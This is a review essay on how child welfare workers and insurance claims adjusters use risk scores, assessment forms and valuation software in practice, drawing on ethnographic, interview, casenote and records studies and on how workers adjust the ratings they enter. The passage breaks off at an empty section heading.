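# How frontline workers use algorithmic tools in practice: evidence from ethnographic and process studies

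## Official procedures, observed work and the three kinds of tool studied

Public agencies and insurance companies give many of their frontline workers scored forms or software to help them decide cases. Frontline workers are employees who decide cases one at a time, often under pressure to get through many of them. They include caseworkers who judge whether a child is safe at home, call screeners who sort reports of abuse and claims adjusters who settle injury claims from car accidents. The organisations that build or buy the tools usually describe them as advice. For instance, *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, presents the score the county has applied to child maltreatment reports since 2016 as a complement to human decisions, not a replacement for them. Whether a tool works as advice depends on what workers do with it, and researchers have recorded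 meetings, sat in offices and interviewed staff to find out.

### One report, told twice

When a teacher calls the child protection office of Douglas County, Colorado, about a pupil with a bruise, the office can screen in the report, which means opening an investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without one. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), written by the team that built the county's scoring tool, describes the steps that policy prescribes. Overnight, a computer matches the family to existing state records, and a statistical model turns those records into a score from 1 to 20. The next morning, a group of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers reads the report, looks up the family's earlier dealings with child protection and the courts, works through a set of questions about risk and safety, and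 reaches a decision. The group opens the score only after deciding, and then considers whether to change the decision. A supervisor approves the result. If the group wants to screen out a report about a child under six, a second supervisor reviews the decision. The investigator who takes on a screened-in case does not get the score.

After some argument and a four-week trial of both orders, the county decided to show the score last. Showing it first might have saved time and made teams less likely to look only for evidence that fitted their first impression, but staff worried that a team that saw a high score at the start would screen in the case without further thought.

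*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 videotaped meetings of these teams, covering 207 reports. Teams typically discussed a report for about twelve minutes, though some took one minute and others forty. They spent roughly three minutes on the family's history and four and a half on the report itself. Much of the discussion concerned things nobody in the room knew, such as how an injury happened or whether a custody dispute lay behind an accusation. Workers sometimes tried to guess the score before seeing it. In one meeting a worker guessed 8, and the talk turned to how much history the family had with the agency. The program ran once a day at the close of business, so a report that came in after five in the afternoon might not have a score when the team discussed it. Teams then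 speculated about what the score would have been.

Eiermann and colleagues report that the teams kept closely to the prescribed order, so none of this amounts to disobedience. The workflow includes a step at which the team weighs the score, but it gives no method for doing so. Trainers told staff that they could investigate a family with a low score and close a report with a high one, so the teams had to work out for themselves what counted as high and what to do when they disagreed with the score. How they did this is part of observed practice, meaning what researchers see, record or document workers doing. The transcripts come from one county in the tool's early days, and the workers knew that researchers were watching. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of what can happen at such a step than of what usually happens.

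### Discretion and the limits of rules

*Street-Level Bureaucracy*, by the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980), is the standard account of why so much depends on employees at this level. Street-level bureaucrats, such as teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and welfare clerks, are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have "substantial discretion in the execution of their work". Discretion here means room to decide the kind, amount and quality of the benefits and penalties that an agency hands out. Lipsky argued that these individual decisions together become the agency's policy, whatever the legislature intended.

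An agency that dislikes the result can write more rules, but Lipsky doubted that this would remove discretion. Welfare regulations were already so long, and changed so often, that staff could only apply them selectively. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format. In others, the public wants officials to respond to the individual with compassion as well as impartiality. Lipsky added that discretion supports workers' self-respect and leads clients to believe that workers hold the key to their well-being, which helps legitimize the welfare state. Claims adjusters fall outside the definition because they work for private firms, but the argument about complicated cases still applies to them, even though the point about the welfare state hardly does.

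Lipsky describes a rule that was meant to do much the same job as an algorithm. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted a formula under which applicants would receive offers only from the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused them would go to the bottom of the list. Many employees objected, partly out of concern for the elderly white tenants they had traditionally favoured. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies while processing others routinely. Files went missing, and project managers failed to report vacancies to the central office. The formula stayed in force, but the staff controlled the information that went into it, and the integration plan failed. Discretion can protect families from a foolish rule, but it can also defeat a fair rule and preserve an old prejudice.

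Researchers disagree about whether computers will remove the discretion that paper rules left to workers. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that in large executive agencies, algorithms and digital decision trees were fast coming to settle nearly every decision in advance, and expert systems were replacing case managers. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, take a different view, based on the work of the French sociologist Michel Crozier. He had studied a state-owned industrial monopoly whose rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Maintenance workers there gained considerable power because only they could repair the machines. By analogy, Pääkkönen and colleagues expect human discretion in an automated system to concentrate wherever uncertainty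 remains. The two accounts probably fit different kinds of work. A speeding fine is based on a camera measurement that needs little interpretation, whereas staff who receive a teacher's account of a bruise have to interpret it.

### Why a procedure does not describe the work

Even where rules are explicit and nobody wants to evade them, following them takes work that the rules do not describe. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman showed this in *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), using audio recordings made in 1979 in the accounting office of a large corporation. The office had a seven-step procedure for paying suppliers. In outline, a clerk files a copy of the purchase order, receives a record of the goods delivered, matches both to the supplier's invoice, checks the figures, arranges payment and files the papers together.

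Then a past-due invoice arrived for two items from an order of eight. The purchase order was missing. The delivery record listed all eight items as received, but the file of paid invoices showed payment for only two others, which left six apparently unpaid. The supplier said that paying for the two items on the new invoice would complete the order. The clerk and her supervisor went through the supplier's whole folder until the clerk noticed that one of the paid invoices was only the second page of two. The tax on it was wrong for the single line of goods it listed, so the lost first page must have listed the four missing items, which the office had already paid for. The supervisor told the clerk to ring the supplier and offer to pay the overdue bill in return for a copy of the lost page.

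With the history established, the office could pay as though the record were complete and fill in the documents afterwards. The staff wanted the firm to pay what it owed and the file to show why. Suchman saw their assembling of an orderly file as the way an accounting office answers for its actions, not as faking. An auditor who opened the folder later would find the papers the procedure requires but no trace of the search. Suchman offered the episode as suggestive, and it is a single case from a setting with unusually clear rules, but it bears directly on casework. A completed file is good evidence that the paperwork was done, but much weaker evidence of the order in which things happened or of what settled the decision.

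Safety researchers describe this gap as the difference between "work as imagined" and "work as done". In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) defines work as imagined as the assumptions, stated or unstated, that people hold about how work should be done. Work as done is how people actually do it, on one occasion or routinely. Hollnagel traces the distinction to French ergonomists writing in 1955. He argues that every procedure presupposes certain conditions, a "world as imagined", and that these conditions are stable only in a few tightly controlled industries, such as chip production. The problem is worse when people write procedures for others, because they do so earlier, from somewhere else and with partly outdated information, whereas people who depart from their own plan for the day notice at once and adjust.

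Hollnagel objects to assuming that the plan is right and the practice wrong, and wants managers to study the difference to learn what shapes the work. That advice applies only partly to welfare offices. In aviation, managers and crews broadly agree on what a good outcome is, whereas the Boston housing clerks departed from their procedure to defeat its purpose.

### Forms, scores and valuations

Three kinds of tool recur in the field studies, and they differ in who supplies the information and in what comes back.

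A structured assessment form is a fixed list of items that a worker scores. A child protection caseworker might record the number of earlier reports about a family, whether a caregiver misuses drugs and whether the housing is safe. Each answer carries points, and the total places the family at a level such as low, moderate or high risk. Other forms produce a level of need for services. The worker supplies every answer, and many require judgment, so the result partly reflects what the worker already thinks.

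People who consult a computed risk score may not enter any data themselves. The Douglas County model takes 460 predictors from child welfare and public benefits records, most of them entered by other people for other reasons. Its prediction target is the child's removal from home by the authorities within two years. It estimates the chance of removal using lasso regression, a statistical method that shrinks the weights of less useful predictors towards zero. When Eiermann and colleagues collected their data, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and children with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance. The content of the teacher's call does not affect the score. Agencies want such scores because screening on the report alone misses many children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) calculate from California records for 2014 to 2019 that most first-time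 confirmed victims of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that the agency did not investigate.

Private insurers use claims valuation software, of which Colossus is the best-known product. An adjuster reads the injured person's medical records and enters the diagnoses, the treatment and its length, and any lasting impairment. The program returns a sum or a range for the injury, including pain and suffering, which the adjuster uses to negotiate a settlement. The insurer can also raise or lower the values that the program assigns to injuries, which is called tuning, so two firms may get different figures for the same broken wrist. These figures can't be checked against a later outcome, as a risk score can be checked against what later happened to the child.

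### Who decides, the person or the machine

Engineers classify such arrangements by level of automation. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in their work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In its usual form, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and is less and less obliged to inform the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, separates four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out)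 and allows each its own level. On this scheme the Douglas County tool automates much of the analysis but almost none of the selection, since it does not recommend screening in or out. Both schemes classify a tool's design, and an office may use the tool differently.

A shorter vocabulary, common in debates about autonomous weapons, places the person in, on or out of the loop. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot act without a human decision, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can step in, and out of the loop if it acts and no one can intervene. Officially, all three kinds of tool leave the worker in the loop. Eiermann and colleagues call a score that feeds into a human decision "algorithm-in-the-loop", a phrase that emphasises the person's process and presents the machine as an addition to it. Being in or on the loop guarantees little by itself.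 *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out: organisations automate a task because the machine does it more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that the machine is working.

Psychologists have named two ways people can go wrong when using a tool. Automation bias is a tendency to defer to the tool over one's own judgment. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the tool did not prompt them. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015 for experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm forecast better. Writers on public agencies often use the term more loosely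 to mean ignoring a tool.

For *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Thea Snow interviewed 13 children's services practitioners in Britain and the United States, and most showed neither deference nor aversion to their tool. Nine said the tool would sometimes, but not always, lead them to reconsider or change a decision. Aversion was less common and deference rare. The proportions are weak evidence because the answers were self-reported and five of the 13 were not yet using their tool in daily work, but the middle category is still hard to dismiss. It includes selective use, in which a worker relies on a tool in some cases and not in others. Combining the tool with judgment does not ensure a good decision. Seven of the nine also showed signs of bias when Snow gave them test cases, for example by treating a child as high-risk because a similar case had gone wrong the week before.

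The word "bias" is also difficult to apply because it implies a mistake. Deference means following a tool's output where one's own judgment would have differed, and it is a mistake only if the worker's judgment was better, which an observer in the room seldom knows. Some behaviour also has little to do with trust in the tool. A worker ordered to use a score may show token compliance, opening and recording it but deciding as before, whether or not the score seems accurate. Others work around a tool to get through the day's cases. Both psychological terms also describe a reaction to an existing output, but the Boston clerks acted before there was one, when they decided whose application was an emergency and which vacancies to report.

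## How researchers observe tool use inside agencies and firms

The decisive work may happen before anyone applies a tool, as in the Boston housing offices, or in a meeting afterwards, as in Douglas County. To follow a tool from start to finish, a researcher would need to observe several places at once, and agencies seldom grant access to even one. Most studies therefore rely on one or two kinds of evidence, each of them incomplete.

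### Watching and asking

In participant observation, a researcher spends long periods in a workplace, attends its ordinary activities and takes notes. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) draws on such fieldwork at an English social welfare organisation that was introducing a machine-learning tool into a programme to prevent falls among older people. Between December 2022 and May 2023, the lead author observed for over 100 hours, held 53 interviews, some of them informal, and read internal project documents. An observer who stays that long can notice delays and repairs that people would not think to mention in an interview, but misses what happens elsewhere in the organisation. The interviewees were data scientists, project managers, consultants and service administrators, so the fieldwork is better evidence of how an organisation installs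 a tool than of how frontline workers use it.

Observing work done without a tool can also provide a baseline, so that later researchers don't mistake an old habit for an effect of the tool, as they easily could. For *Sibyl* (2021), a project on making model predictions usable for child welfare screeners, researchers travelled to a Colorado county to watch teams decide without the model. Screening a case took five to ten minutes, much of it spent identifying signs of risk and protection and weighing them against each other. The team decided after one or two minutes of discussion.

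In contextual inquiry, the researcher sits beside the worker during real tasks and asks about them as they happen. This can reveal what a score meant to a call screener, which a silent observer may not learn from watching her glance at it and move on. Researchers combined this method with interviews at the child welfare agency in Allegheny County, and *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that workers there had little or no opportunity to learn about the scoring tool or how to work with it. The drawback is that questions can prompt new reflection, so a screener who had paid no attention to a score may come up with a reason for it when asked.

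Retrospective interviews cover cases that researchers could not have watched, but they depend on memory. For *All Unhappy Families*, a dissertation on structured assessment forms in child protection, Bosk (2015) interviewed 66 people in two states. In one state, 35 frontline workers gave her more than 70 hours of interviews. She asked each worker to describe how a neglect case normally runs, then the most recent one they had completed, then a difficult case and an easy one. She waited until after these accounts to bring up the assessment forms, unless the worker had already done so, and then went through the completed forms for the cases described.

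Much of what the interviews reveal depends on the order of the questions. The official version and a real case come up in the same conversation, so the differences between them are easy to see. Asking for the latest case makes it harder for the worker to pick a flattering one. If a worker explains a whole decision without mentioning the form, that gives some indication of how much it mattered. Bosk still could not independently confirm that events had unfolded as the workers remembered them.

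### The filmed meetings in Douglas County

Recordings don't rely on anyone's memory, but few agencies permit them. Douglas County allowed recording during a randomised trial of its scoring tool, in which chance determined whether a team would see the score. Eiermann and colleagues, none of whom had helped to build the tool, obtained videotapes of 52 meetings, of which 41 had saved properly and could be transcribed. Research assistants told speakers apart by details such as clothing, so they could distinguish people within a meeting but not identify them across meetings. The transcripts therefore can't show whether ten sceptical remarks came from ten workers or from one worker who attended often.

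Eiermann and colleagues value the transcripts because they record actual deliberation, whereas interviews record recollections and experiments with invented cases record hypothetical choices. This is an advantage, but the transcripts include only what people said aloud, so they don't show when a worker gave a score some weight without mentioning it.

Under the county's data use agreement, the researchers may not share the recordings or transcripts with anyone outside the project. They must keep the data on a secure server at Cornell University and destroy them when the agreement ends. These conditions are strict because the teams were discussing alleged abuse in identifiable families. The researchers have published their analysis code and their procedures for sorting the workers' remarks into themes, but other scholars can't run the code on the original data or check the transcripts for other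 interpretations. Once the data are destroyed, the researchers won't be able to recheck their analysis either.

Tying research to an evaluation can give researchers access, but it has another drawback. The evaluation becomes part of the working day and can make the practice they came to observe less ordinary. In *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) studied two county agencies through 26 interviews, 21 documents and seven observations of the tool in use. They then took their first findings to eleven focus groups, where 39 workers, supervisors, leaders, developers and evaluators could correct them. One obstacle staff described was the difficulty of using the tool in the context of a research study.

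### What agencies ask and what researchers give up

Access often begins with personal contacts. A mentor with connections in one state's child welfare system helped Bosk gain access there, and a colleague at a university law clinic made further introductions. Four agency directors gave their approval. She recruited workers at three training courses and at a staff meeting where an area director presented the project, and later through colleagues of people she had already interviewed. She offered each participant a $25 gift card. She held many of the interviews in libraries and a community centre, away from supervisors, which probably encouraged candour. One worker, for example, admitted to completing a safety form at the end of a case, although the rules required it near the start.

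Bosk gave every person, office and agency a false name and could not publicly thank the four directors, because naming them might have exposed the people she interviewed. This makes her work harder to check, since a reader who wants to compare her account with the policies of "State A" must first work out which state it is.

A single contact can also determine whom a researcher meets. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), a study of software for matching homeless people to housing, recruited all 13 interviewees through one person at LAHSA, the homeless services authority in Los Angeles. The interviewees either advised the authority directly or represented leading service providers. That suits a study of policymakers' opinions, but critics outside the contact's circle had little chance of taking part. A university ethics board approved the study, but such boards mainly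 check whether a study protects its participants, not whether they are representative.

Some agencies also help set the research question. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) grew out of a collaboration with a large Canadian child welfare agency whose managers worried that caseworkers stayed involved with some families for unnecessarily long periods. Researchers and agency practitioners explored together whether language models could help by analysing casenotes, the running accounts that caseworkers write about each family. This arrangement gives researchers material they could not otherwise obtain and makes it more likely that someone will use the results. But the study starts from management's view of the problem, and a caseworker might have asked why the agency considered the extra months unnecessary.

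### Casenotes and system records

Casenotes let researchers study past work without relying on anyone's memory of it years later. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) analyses 9,719 entries about 310 families, written between May 2019 and October 2020 at an agency in the American Midwest. The notes came from a team that helps parents regain custody of their children. Staff at the agency spend about half their time on documentation, and supervisors check that they update the notes every two weeks.

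The researchers used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together, called topics. It can handle far more text than a person could read closely, but people have to choose the number of topics and decide what each one means. The team tried every number from 1 to 30, found that measures of coherence and overlap favoured 14, 17, 22 or 29, and settled on 17 after reading the output. Three of the researchers then read the notes most typical of each topic and named it, and caseworkers compared the names with the original notes and suggested changes.

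Several topics covered work that an extensive earlier ethnography at the same agency had missed. Caseworkers arranged medical consent between birth parents and foster parents, managed medication schedules, and went with families to medical appointments and court hearings. Job descriptions from two agencies in the region did not list these tasks either. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the ethnographers had observed meetings and interviewed caseworkers, while much of this work took place in clinics, courtrooms and private homes.

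The ethnography also shows what the case notes can leave out. It recorded caseworkers' frustration with the algorithms the state required them to use, and such complaints are unlikely to appear in notes that judges and parents' lawyers read. One of the 17 topics covers home visits and the scoring of assessments, but a note, like the accounting file, can show that a worker completed a form while revealing little about why she chose her answers. Saxena and colleagues classified almost 87 percent of the sentences as neutral in tone and concluded that the notes were mostly descriptive. But the agency trains its staff to write that way, so a neutral tone is poor evidence that the notes are complete.

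Saxena and colleagues' attempt to measure power shows how easily text can mislead. They used a list of 1,737 verbs to raise or lower a person's power score according to who did what to whom in each sentence. By this measure, child welfare staff had the least power over the other parties and foster children had the most. That would be an absurd description of the child protection system, since the staff's recommendations help a court decide whether a child goes home. The researchers warn that the method can't detect structural power, that families' own accounts are missing, and that the method would be unsuitable for notes by investigators, who hold more power over parents.

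To protect the families' privacy, the researchers checked the notes against census surnames and lists of popular baby names and removed the matches, but names that are also ordinary words, such as Brown, stayed in. They returned to a version with the names for the power analysis because they needed to know who was who.

System records, or logs, contain less detail about each case but cover many more cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines what call workers in Allegheny County did when the tool gave them erroneous scores. Such errors work almost like an experiment, because if workers simply defer to the tool, their decisions should follow the wrong scores. This tests deference more directly than an interview could. But workers also hear what the caller reports, which a log of scores and decisions usually leaves out. When a screener closes a high-scoring case, the data may not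 show whether the screener had a good reason or never looked at the score.

### Christin's advice on closed systems

Even a researcher with full access to the office may learn little about the software. In *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, Angèle Christin (2020) draws on work by Jenna Burrell to list four obstacles. Owners keep code secret, most people can't read it, machine-learning models may be unintelligible even to experts, and some programs are too large for anyone to trace a result to its cause. A common response is to audit a system by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Christin recommends that ethnographers stop trying to work out what happens inside the software and instead study how people and tools adapt to each other, and she offers three strategies for doing so.

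Christin calls one of her research strategies refraction, after the bending of light as it passes from one medium to another. The researcher looks at what changes when a tool enters a workplace with its own hierarchy and habits. In her fieldwork in American and French newsrooms, some journalists dismissed software that counted readers as a source of "vanity metrics", while others welcomed the counts as democratic feedback. Since the tools were similar, the difference must come largely from the newsrooms.

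Comparison means studying tools in different settings and asking what explains the differences. Christin and Sarah Brayne compared predictive software in police departments and criminal courts, and traced part of the difference in its use to the stricter hierarchy of the police. Christin's third strategy, triangulation, uses algorithms as research instruments. For a project on YouTube celebrity gossip, she and a colleague found interviewees by following recommendations from YouTube, Twitter and Instagram.

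Refraction and comparison transfer easily to welfare offices. Bosk, for example, compared two states that used versions of the same assessment system, which let her separate the effects of the form from those of state policy. Triangulation in Christin's sense has little use there, because caseworkers don't depend on recommendation feeds to reach one another. Christin's claim that comparison can also help explain how a closed tool works seems too hopeful. An ethnographer can show that a team set aside a high score and why, but needs records of later outcomes to judge whether the score was accurate.

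### Private insurers and access by force of law

Christin concedes that her approach does not solve the problem of gaining access. Technology companies are wary of outsiders, and she borrows the anthropologist Ulf Hannerz's description of ethnography as "an art of the possible". Insurers have even stronger reasons to keep researchers out. Claimants' lawyers would like to know the money values in an insurer's claims software, and an observer's notes on how adjusters reach low offers could become evidence in court. Public agencies must answer to elected officials and comply with public-records laws, but private insurers have no comparable duty to open their files to the public.

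Outsiders know claims software mainly from lawsuits, such as the Hensley class action over Colossus, and from former employees. A court can order a company to hand over manuals and emails and can make its managers answer questions under oath. These documents may contain instructions that no visitor would see. But lawyers choose them to win a case, settlements often keep the rest private, and the practices may be years old by the time anyone reads about them. A manual also can't show whether adjusters followed it. Former adjusters can describe that, though some have grievances and some are paid witnesses. When a former adjuster's account matches the manual, the two together are more convincing than either alone.

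Regulators who inspect claim files have an advantage over most researchers because they can choose the files and the company can't easily refuse, but they still depend largely on what staff wrote down. For research outside formal proceedings, Christin points to what the anthropologist Nick Seaver calls scavenging, which means piecing together press releases, conference conversations and off-the-record remarks. This method suits the study of insurers, although it reveals more about how they describe their tools than about adjusters' daily work.

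Freedom-of-information requests make records easier to get from public agencies than from firms. Christin describes how the news organisation ProPublica used such requests to obtain more than 10,000 files on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. ProPublica concluded that the tool discriminated against African Americans. It also published the data, which academics used to propose other measures of fairness. Other researchers cannot reuse the Douglas County transcripts in this way. However, transcripts might have captured how judges interpreted the COMPAS scores, which the Broward files could not show.

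Researchers who request records can obtain only what an agency has documented. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) notes that the US Department of Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool used in suicide prevention without documenting what it had learned. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025. Researchers can use that list to decide where to start, but it doesn't describe what staff do with the tools. Private organisations also run parts of some public programmes. In Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, managed care organisations run coverage for many patients. They already use AI to sort patients by risk and manage their use of treatment, but according to *Building and Governing AI Systems*, they publish very little about their methods.

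### How far to trust the field studies

This research covers very few places. In 2015 Bosk counted only three earlier qualitative studies of statistical risk assessments in use, and just one concerned child welfare. The literature has grown since, but there are more papers than sites, with several papers each on Allegheny County and the Midwestern agency. *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems* (Gibbs, Loper and colleagues, 2024) shares four authors with the paper by Farley and colleagues and also reports on two county agencies, so it would be a mistake to count the two as separate confirmation. Gibbs, Loper and colleagues found that communication inside the agency, local policy and differences between staff roles all affected how useful practitioners thought the tool was, and these factors vary from one office to the next.

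A few sites are enough to support some conclusions. If a manual states that workers weigh a score in every case, one well-documented office where they don't is enough to refute it as a general description. Estimating how common such offices are requires studying many more. Ethnographers often stop when further cases reveal nothing new, but that shows only that they have understood the office they studied.

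People may also behave differently when someone is watching. In Douglas County, one worker asked whether the meeting was part of the research and was told yes, "this is why they're watching us". Eiermann and colleagues argue that selective self-censorship is unlikely because the workers did not know what the researchers would look for in the recordings and chatted freely about their personal interests. The chatting is only modest reassurance, since people can talk freely about their weekends and still take care to open the score at the right moment. The workers' awareness of being watched therefore casts most doubt on the finding that teams followed the prescribed order. It casts less doubt on the finding that teams often kept to their own decisions when these conflicted with the score, unless they wanted to impress the researchers with their independence.

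Researchers' dependence on willing agencies is harder to correct for, because agencies that refuse provide no data. Those that admit researchers may well be more confident in their tools or more careful with them. If so, problems found there probably occur elsewhere too, while good practice may not. Christin mentions an exercise by the sociologist Mitchell Duneier, who asks ethnographers to imagine how the people who refused to talk to them would react to the finished analysis. The exercise is useful but cannot replace evidence from those people. Lawsuits and records requests help more because they can reach organisations that would never have volunteered, though they tend to reach those already suspected of wrongdoing.

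Tools and offices also change after the fieldwork ends. Douglas County has updated its model since the filming, and its teams moved their meetings online during the pandemic. The county's overall rate of screening in reports fell by 8 to 10 percent between 2020 and 2025 as it tried to correct the over-reporting of families of colour. Repeated fieldwork would be the best way to follow such changes. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* reviews 22 studies that followed machine-learning tools over time, but the ethnographies among them come mostly from health care. System records are easier to check because they keep accumulating after the researchers leave. If teams began to screen in many more reports with the same score, researchers would have good reason to observe them again.

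## How workers shape the information they enter

Frontline workers make many of the entries in system records, and the records are only as reliable as those entries. A worker who knows what the total on a structured assessment form will trigger can change an answer to get a different result. Claims adjusters learned to do this with Colossus, and some caseworkers fill in the form only after they have made their decision. The best field evidence of how workers steer results comes from child welfare.

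### From an item to a result

Before choosing a rating, a worker has to interpret both the facts of the case and the item on the form. In *Protecting Children, Preserving Families*, Scherz (2011) describes a state training day for child protection staff in an urban California county. Thirty-five social workers applied a generic risk form to an invented case, in which a three-year-old had injuries to her face and neck after stepping into a fight between her parents. They worked through 12 factors for judging immediate safety and 15 for choosing a level of services. Everyone at Scherz's table had decided from the opening description and said no further information would change their minds, but one wanted to remove the child and others wanted to keep her at home. The trainer then said removal was correct. The form listed factors to consider but gave no method for combining them and no threshold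 for removal.

The form that staff in that county used to document real decisions had the same gap. One social worker told Scherz that it had about 16 categories, each rated high, medium or low. He said he could mark them all high and close the case, or mark them all low and remove the child, and his supervisor would sign either way. He had little reason to distort the ratings because they didn't determine the decision, but workers have more reason to do so when a rating triggers an action.

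The Washington Assessment of Risk Model, or WARM, is a form of this second kind. More than 30 US states have adopted it, according to Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*. A caseworker in Washington State rated a family's overall risk from 0 to 5, and the rating determined the type of investigation. A caseworker might hesitate between 2, moderately low, and 3, moderate. If she enters 2, she has to review the family's earlier reports and call people who know them, but she does not have to meet the child or the parents. The agency refers the family to community services and soon closes the case. If she enters 3, she must interview the child and the caretaker face to face and carry out further assessments. Since either rating would be defensible, a worker who is uneasy about the family can choose 3 to make sure that someone sees the child, while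 an overloaded colleague can choose 2 on the same facts.

With a paper form, the worker may have to guess where a threshold lies. Software that shows the result at once lets her go back, change a rating and look again. Unlike an override, such a change is hard to detect afterwards. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers could depart from the usual rule for assigning people to shelter or housing. The researchers reconstructed the rule from the data and found that departures shifted towards a type of housing when people had recently left that housing and freed places. They could count these departures because the assignments did not match the rule, but when a caseworker changes an answer instead, the assignment matches and the records show full compliance.

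### The CANS assessment in Wisconsin

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) gives the fullest account of workers entering, checking and revising ratings. The researchers spent two years studying a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that works under contract to the state and takes over a family's case once state investigators have confirmed abuse or neglect. Saxena observed 80 team meetings, 25 held in the first 45 days of a case and 55 held later to discuss finding the child a permanent home. The researchers also interviewed 20 staff. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) covers eight months and 55 meetings in the same child welfare system and gives more detail on each tool. The interviewees in the two papers match so closely in job and years of experience that they are almost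 certainly the same people, so the papers are not independent evidence.

State law requires the agency to use the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. It has 104 items in eight areas, and its designers meant it to help the people involved in a child's care share what they knew. The state also uses the scores to determine which mental health services a child should receive, the level of foster home from 1 to 5, and the rate the state pays the foster parents. The greater the recorded need, the more highly trained the foster home should be and the more the state pays. Caseworkers complete the assessment within 30 days of a child's arrival or move, and again every six months.

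The items cover the child's behaviour over the previous 30 days, and the caseworker learns about it mainly from the foster parents, who have a financial interest in the answers. Staff are supposed to talk to teachers and others as well, but one consultant said that caseworkers with high caseloads speak only to the foster parents. The caseworker typically scores the items on paper during the conversation and later enters the scores into a computer, which calculates the rate. If the foster parents think the rate is too low, the caseworker changes the scores to raise it. One supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and demanded the same for the next. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise a rate without attracting attention.

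Staff had reasons to go along with this. Good foster homes were scarce, base pay was low, and children who move repeatedly have trouble forming lasting relationships. When foster parents took a child to therapy and activities and the child's behaviour improved, the next assessment lowered their pay. According to one supervisor, devoted foster parents could receive half as much as others who made no effort. Caseworkers' yearly reviews depended partly on submitting the assessments on time, so they also had reason to settle the matter quickly.

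Staff also changed some scores for reasons that had little to do with bargaining. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to leave work to provide full-time care. The assessment covered only the past 30 days, so staff raised the scores before the crisis began. When the software recommended a residential centre that had no openings, they changed the scores so they could place the child in a group home or foster home, even one poorly equipped for the child's needs.

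Saxena and Guha call these changes repair work, the extra labour of keeping a process going when a tool has disrupted it. A program director at the agency took a similar view. "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm," she said, because staff had always interpreted and bent policy to make it work for people. But a supervisor there called CANS "a manipulative tool being used to barter off children".

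Because of these repairs, children with exaggerated scores went to therapy they did not need, and an underfunded system paid for it. Policymakers had expected spending to fall as good care reduced children's needs, but the agency's data specialists showed the researchers cases in which the payment kept rising. The agency could not easily examine the problem because it had to record its cases in a state database and could not download them for its own analysis.

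It is harder to say how common the practice was. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees complained that CANS left them no room for discretion, but only two were case managers, the staff who deal with foster parents directly. Most were supervisors or consultants. Foster parents, case managers and supervisors also negotiated pay among themselves, outside the consultations that made up most of the meetings the researchers observed. The researchers therefore probably heard about most of the rescoring rather than seeing it, and they did not compare original scores with revised ones. Their evidence establishes that experienced staff knew the practice well, but not how many children's scores were wrong or by how much.

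Incentives can push ratings down as well as up. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which clinical therapists were more likely than caseworkers to record mental health needs on CANS. Training explains part of the difference, but therapists also earn money by treating the needs they find, whereas a caseworker who records a need has to find a provider and arrange appointments.

The agency's tool for assessing the risk of sex trafficking had a stricter threshold. Staff applied it to foster children over ten and ticked indicators such as unexplained money or clothes, travel out of the area, and unwillingness to talk about an older partner. If a child had two "at-risk" indicators, the child's own team kept monitoring the case. The team had to refer the child to a specialist unit if there were three, or if there was even one indicator in either of the two more serious categories. One case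 manager worked with a teenager who had a long-term boyfriend, and colleagues who saw the form wondered whether he was a pimp. The case manager knew the girl and saw no need for a referral, which would have given the girl a new case manager and ended a relationship that had taken time to build. Fourteen of the 20 interviewees said the tool had made staff more alert to trafficking, but the specialist unit was receiving many referrals that did not need its expertise.

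### A tool without a single result

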